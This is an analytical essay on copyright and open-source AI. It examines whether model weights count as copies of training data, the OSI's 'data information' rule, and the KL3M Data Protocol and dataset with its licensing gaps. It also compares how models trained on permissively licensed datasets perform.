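The comparison with compression shows that computation alone does not remove copyright. US law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be perceived or reproduced, either directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A compressed file fits that definition, and so do the weights of Linux as a Model if they can reliably reproduce the source. Something can lose detail and still be a copy, as a compressed photograph is. But gzip restores the whole file every time, while a large model reproduces some passages exactly, others roughly and most not at all, so its weights may contain a copy of one work and not of another.

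Another participant recalled research suggesting that models memorise 1 or 2 per cent of their training data, and certainly less than 10 per cent. Bommarito answered that the percentage does not matter legally. He argued that copying only a small part of a program does not entitle anyone to break its copyleft licence, and that even 10 per cent of millions of documents is a serious risk.

He is right that the share of the training set a model memorises is the wrong measure. A model could memorise 1 per cent of its data and still hold thousands of complete works. But the share of each work it memorises does matter, because courts can disregard trivial copying and the amount taken is one of the fair use factors.

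In his draft book, Bommarito lists later studies that found verbatim copying in commercial models. In one, ChatGPT reproduced 72 of 240 poems. He also cites January 2026 work by Ahmed and colleagues, who reconstructed a Harry Potter book almost perfectly. Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models keep only general patterns. But researchers tend to test famous works, which probably appear often in training data and are therefore easier to memorise.

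Some of his other figures need more care. He writes that over 5 per cent of ChatGPT's output consisted of 50-token copies of training data, but the researchers used an attack that, by his own account, raised the rate 150-fold. The result is relevant to whether the model's weights contain copies, because it shows what someone can extract from them, but it does not show what ordinary users receive.

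### What the definition should require

The OSI's answer was to require "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" using the same or similar data. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, it argued that if developers had to publish the data itself, a model's status would vary by place and time. For example, the Pile appeared to be legal to share in Japan, but its distributors had taken it down after an infringement complaint elsewhere. Some privacy-preserving methods can also train a model without ever assembling a dataset. The OSI also feared that developers who disclosed their sources would be sued, while companies that used the same material secretly would not.

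A forum participant added that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works for analysis, but not republish them. The participant argued that if open-source developers had to publish their datasets, they could not rely on those exceptions, while makers of closed models still could.

These are good reasons not to require publication, but they do not address Bommarito's example. The Linux source was already public, so his model would have passed even a rule requiring publication of the full dataset. It would also pass the stricter test of Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition. According to FOSS Force, Perens would treat training data as the model's source code and require it to meet that definition, which the GPL already does. The problem with Linux as a Model is that the licence on the weights does not match the licence on the data,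 so only a rule about compatible licences would catch it.

Bommarito also made a broader demand. He wrote that no model could be "open" if its developer had trained it on "stolen" or "closed source" data. Closed data is not necessarily stolen. A European developer may lawfully train on a closed news article under the EU exceptions, so a rule requiring lawful data would admit a model that a rule requiring open data would exclude. The OSI rejected the comparison with theft, saying there was no general agreement that data mining was theft.

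Version 1.0, which the OSI released in October 2024, kept the data information approach. Developers must describe all their training data and list where others can obtain the public and purchasable parts, but they need not publish the data. A reader commenting beneath Schneier (2024), *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, quoted a defence of this rule that used the example of medical AI, where developers may be unable to share data legally. The new version gives outsiders more help in checking provenance, which Bommarito cares about, but it does not make a lawful or compatible licence a condition of being open. In practice, the label is still used loosely, and the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that nearly 60 per cent of models described as "open" have no licence.

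Bommarito wanted the OSI and Creative Commons to write legal requirements for training data together. In *Welcome diverse approaches to training data within a unified Open Source AI Definition*, he pointed out that none of the OSI's licences deals with data, whereas Creative Commons maintains licences that do. A Creative Commons board member agreed in the same thread that the two bodies should work together, but thought they would need shared rules for governing data and making it available, as well as licensing standards.

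Bommarito's original post asked for "common-sense requirements" but did not draft any. The OSI could not have excluded Linux as a Model without deciding when weights are an adaptation of the training data, and the forum could not agree on that.

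## KL3M: choosing training data by legal status

Bommarito wanted a legal rule from the OSI but did not draft one for it. In 2025, he and his co-authors published the rule they use for KL3M, called the KL3M Data Protocol. It is a series of three tests, and a source that passes any one of them can enter the dataset. They wanted criteria that developers could apply themselves, without relying on fair use and waiting for a court to decide.

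### The three tests

The developer takes the questions in this order:

1. Was the work free of copyright when its author created it?
2. If not, has it since entered the public domain?
3. If it is still under copyright, does its licence allow training without heavy conditions?

A federal regulation passes at the first question because federal employees wrote it as part of their jobs. State laws and court opinions also pass there under the government edicts doctrine, the rule that nobody can own the law. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1834 and applied it again in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), when it held that Georgia could not copyright the official notes to its statutes.

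The copyright on the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* has expired, so the book passes at the second question. KL3M uses it in place of a recent edition because many legal definitions have barely changed in centuries. A work can also enter the public domain if its owner gives up all rights, usually with a standard Creative Commons declaration called CC0.

The EU still holds copyright in the text of its Official Journal, so whether the text passes depends on the licence. A 2011 European Commission decision lets anyone reuse the material if they acknowledge the source. One credit to the EU covers the whole collection, so the condition is easy to meet and the text passes. A journal article under CC BY-NC fails all three tests, because its author still owns it and the licence forbids commercial use.

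The authors apply these rules to the Creative Commons licences:

| Licence | Condition | KL3M's rule |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | None | Always include |
| CC BY | Credit the author | Include only if developers can realistically give credit |
| CC BY-SA | Share adaptations on the same terms | Always exclude |
| CC BY-NC | No commercial use | Always exclude |
| CC BY-ND | No adaptations | Always exclude |
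| Combinations of SA, NC and ND | Several of the above | Always exclude |

The rules on share-alike and no-adaptations licences are cautious because they treat a trained model as a possible adaptation of its training text, a question the courts have not settled. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a similar rule for medical articles, which accepts CC BY and CC0 but excludes share-alike licences. However, that rule was applied only when adapting an existing model, Qwen3-4B-Base, whose developers have not published its training data.

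### Tracing a document

The KL3M project stores each document in three stages. The first stage saves the original file with its web address or other source, a note of its licence and a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Anyone can compute it again later, and the result will be different if even one character of the file has changed.

One example is the *Northeastern Loggers' Handbook*, a 168-page government manual from 1951. In the second stage, software extracts the manual's text and saves it with a link to the original file. In the third, it converts the text into tokens and packs them into files that training software can read quickly, each with a link to the extracted text. The licence note and hash stay with the original, so a user can check them by following the links back.

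If someone objects to a document, the developer can find it and remove it from every later file. Removing it from a model already trained on it is much harder. The hash can show that nobody has altered the file, but not that the licence note is correct.

These records are still better than those of some rival datasets. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) found in *The Common Pile v0.1* that Common Corpus lacked full licensing information for some documents. Such records may also matter more in court. Leshchenko (2026) observes in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation* that plaintiffs increasingly focus on where a dataset came from and what records its makers kept.

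### The 2024 models

273 Ventures had sorted its sources by legal status well before it published the protocol. VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* reports that the company spent much of its early period deciding which documents it could use, work that became the DataPack. It manually reviewed 10,000 documents before training the first two models. Those models were trained on 350 billion tokens, more than twice the roughly 150 billion it had advertised for the whole DataPack, so either the collection had grown since its launch or the models were trained on some of the text more than once.

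Training the models took little computing power by the standards of the field. ALEA Institute's *kl3m-170m Model* reports that 273 Ventures trained the smaller one on 12 consumer graphics cards between November 2023 and January 2024, and that it runs on a MacBook Air. The larger one took eight data-centre chips and less than two months. A third model, with 3.7 billion parameters, was trained on a larger cluster in February and March, according to ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model*.

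The institute publishes perplexity scores for the first two. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average error in predicting the next token, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Test text | 170 million parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 2.31 | 2.00 |
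| CNN and *Daily Mail* news | 11.20 | 9.61 |
| Wikipedia | 19.58 | 18.25 |

Both models predict legal text far better than other kinds of text, partly because they trained on similar documents and partly because contracts and statutes repeat stock phrases. 273 Ventures also reported that the larger model had lower perplexity on legal text and Wikipedia than ten other models, including GPT-2 Large, which was then five years old.

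Perplexity is hard to compare between models that split text differently. For example, a tokenizer that treats spaces as separate tokens gives the model many easy predictions, which lowers the average error. ALEA Institute describes KL3M's treatment of spaces as unorthodox, and neither it nor VentureBeat says whether the company corrected for this. Perplexity also does not measure whether a model can answer a question or follow an instruction. The institute recommends the models mainly as a base for further training.

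273 Ventures also found that the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced much less toxic text than other small models, including Microsoft's Phi-2. This is plausible, since regulations contain little toxic language. Lower toxicity is an advantage for a law firm, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

### Fairly Trained certification

The first of these models were less than a month old when Fairly Trained certified KL3M in March 2024. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* allows four kinds of training data:

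- text that the developer has permission to train on under a contract with the rights holder;
- text under a suitable open licence;
- text that the developer owns;
- text in the public domain worldwide.

Developers must also investigate their data suppliers and keep records of the training data they used for each model. If they train on synthetic text, the model that wrote it must meet the same requirements. Fairly Trained invites applications only from developers who do not rely on fair use.

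Applicants explain all this in a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews, and it may ask for more information. The published procedure does not mention inspecting the training documents. Applicants pay $150 to $500 to apply and $500 to $6,000 a year for the certificate, depending on their revenue. Fairly Trained reviews each certificate annually, expects developers to report changes in their practices, and can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges.

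The certificate therefore shows that an outside body found 273 Ventures' account of its data acceptable, but it is weaker evidence about any particular document. It also predates the 2025 dataset by a year, and that dataset includes European and British texts that the 2024 models did not use.

### The 2025 dataset and later models

By April 2025 the collection had grown to 132.3 million original documents, which take up about 28 terabytes. It contained an estimated 1.35 trillion tokens, based on a sample of 57.8 million documents. Processing was unfinished, and about 86 million documents were available in the format for training.

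The subjects are broader than a reader might expect from the legal sources, and include vitamin testing, geological surveys and the safe preparation of turducken (a chicken inside a duck inside a turkey). More than one document in six is longer than 8,000 tokens, which is useful for training models to handle long texts.

The KL3M models published after the data paper have been small. The ALEA Institute's model page lists versions with 170 million and 500 million parameters. ALEA Institute's *KL3M 500M Conservative, Step 100000* describes a model that had processed 8.32 billion tokens, about one-fortieth of the amount used in 2024, and gives no test scores. The model appears to be an experiment in training methods, and is not evidence that the larger dataset produces better models.

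### Is the data "copyright-clean"?

The data paper's title calls the dataset "copyright-clean". Its token counts show that private authors wrote most of it:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share | Main authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings | 975.3 | 72.3% | Companies and their lawyers |
| US laws, regulations, court opinions and agency documents | 141.1 | 10.5% | Officials and judges |
| Patents | 81.6 | 6.0% | Inventors and their lawyers |
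| RECAP court records | 71.3 | 5.3% | Lawyers and judges |
| EU Official Journal | 52.4 | 3.9% | EU institutions |
| Other sources | 26.8 | 2.0% | Mixed |

US law requires public companies to file annual reports, major contracts and other documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in a database called EDGAR. A company keeps its copyright when it files a document. The authors evidently accept this, because they list EDGAR with the copyrighted sources that pass the licence test. They say securities law and EDGAR's terms give the public sufficient rights, but they do not identify a licence or quote any terms that let a developer adapt the text or sell what it builds.

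Companies are unlikely to sue over the use of their EDGAR filings, since they publish them for investors to read and do not usually sell them. That is a good practical reason to use the filings, but it is a judgement about risk, and the protocol was supposed to replace such judgements with clear legal rights.

The argument for using court records has a similar gap. The records come from RECAP, a public archive of federal court documents run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Bommarito and his co-authors rely on the rule for federal government works and on Free Law Project's CC0 declaration. The government rule covers judges' orders, but private lawyers write most briefs and complaints, and Free Law Project cannot waive those lawyers' rights.

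In *White v. West Publishing* (2014), a lawyer named Edward White sued West and LexisNexis for copying his briefs into their legal research databases. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the copying was fair use. He reasoned that a searchable research tool served a different purpose from the original briefs, and that there was no real market for licensing them. The decision would help anyone who trains a model on RECAP, but it depends on fair use, the defence that KL3M was meant to avoid. The finding about the market could also change if developers start paying for legal text.

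The KL3M paper also relies on rules that establish less than it suggests. For patents, it cites a Patent Office regulation that lets applicants reserve copyright in parts of a patent if they allow exact copies of the whole document. For the Federal Depository Library Program, which supplies government publications to libraries, it cites a law that guarantees the public free use of those publications. But free access to a publication does not end the copyright in any private work it contains. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own dataset, where public-domain government documents may quote books still under copyright. The same problem arises with Regulations.gov, which publishes comments from companies and members of the public alongside agency documents.

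The paper is inconsistent about the UK's Open Government Licence. In one passage, it says that this licence and the Open Justice Licence restrict computational analysis and would complicate training. In another, it includes UK legislation under the Open Government Licence and calls that licence compatible with CC BY. The second description is better, because the restriction on computational analysis comes from the Open Justice Licence, which covers court judgments. UK legislation supplies less than 0.2 per cent of the tokens, so the mistake affects little of the dataset.

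A document's copyright status can also differ between countries. When Congress denied copyright to federal works, it left the government free to claim protection abroad. The 1910 *Black's* is safer. Its author died in 1927, so it is also out of copyright in countries that protect works for 70 years after the author's death. The KL3M paper notes that other countries protect their own government documents, but that does not settle whether American documents are protected there. Read literally, Fairly Trained's requirement that works be in the public domain "globally" would exclude many of the documents KL3M depends on.

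Bommarito and colleagues answer such objections only with the general statement that no approach can guarantee complete immunity. They promise a dataset with substantially less legal risk than the usual ones. That claim is convincing, because most of the material comes from official publications or from documents that their authors had to make public, and users can see where each document came from, but the label "copyright-clean" is too strong. A cautious developer could use the source labels to remove EDGAR and RECAP, but that would leave only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than 273 Ventures used for its 2024 models.

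### Capable models without unlicensed text

OpenAI told the House of Lords that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". VentureBeat presented KL3M as a challenge to this argument, but neither model it described was close to a leading one. GPT-3, from 2020, had about 100 times as many parameters as the larger model. Katz made a narrower claim, telling VentureBeat that the team had expected success "in at least a certain scope", especially in law, finance and regulation.

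OpenAI's wording also misses the main issue for Bommarito's argument, which is whether developers can build capable models from text they have permission to use. Openly licensed text is usually still under copyright, and so are most of the filings in KL3M.

Kandpal and colleagues ran the most direct test of KL3M's data by training otherwise identical models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from different datasets. The model trained on their own selection from the Common Pile beat the KL3M and Common Corpus models on every benchmark. They had carefully filtered their data and given more weight to the better sources, so KL3M might have done better after similar treatment. They say KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, and attribute this narrow range to its exclusion of share-alike text. It also contains company filings, but they are right that it has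 far less variety than the Common Pile, which includes Wikipedia, scientific papers, online discussions and computer code.

In the same test, the model trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model was ahead on tests of scientific and academic knowledge but fell well behind on several tests of common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that its training data included too little writing about hobbies, sports and everyday life. KL3M probably contains even less writing of this kind.

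They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. The second was trained on 2 trillion and was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. This is strong evidence that a useful general model can be trained on permission-based text, although the rules for choosing that text were looser than KL3M's. But Llama 2 was two years old by then, and Qwen3 8B, a current model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better on most benchmarks.

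The larger training budget explains part of that gap. Data may explain some of it too, because Kandpal and colleagues reached 2 trillion tokens by repeating their material, some of it up to 16 times. Qwen3's developers used more than 25 times as many tokens as the whole KL3M dataset contains. Other collections can add to the supply, but slowly. Gienapp and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, gathered 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, and they consider it infeasible to get consent from authors across the web.

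A larger comparison supports a similar view of the Common Pile. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares models of four sizes trained on nine datasets with the same method. Models trained on the English part of Common Corpus performed worst at every size. Those trained on the Common Pile selection did better, but did not match those trained on the best filtered web data. The study did not include KL3M.

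A third permissively licensed dataset, MixtureVitae, did much better as the models grew. At 1.7 billion parameters, its average score was close to that of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Almost all of the improvement came from two tests where training on questions, instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu still led 0.64 to 0.59. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone does not predict performance, and that the choice and mixture of material matter too.

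MixtureVitae also contains a large amount of synthetic text, which complicates the comparison. If the models that generated it were trained on unlicensed books and websites, the question of permission would still apply to that training data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text for this reason.

Bommarito and colleagues say that developers could build high-performing models by combining KL3M with selected licensed content, and do not claim that KL3M is enough by itself. Combining the two is more realistic than relying on government documents alone, since publishers could supply the journalism and modern books that KL3M lacks. But Bommarito and colleagues have not trained such a model or estimated how much text it would need or what the licences would cost.
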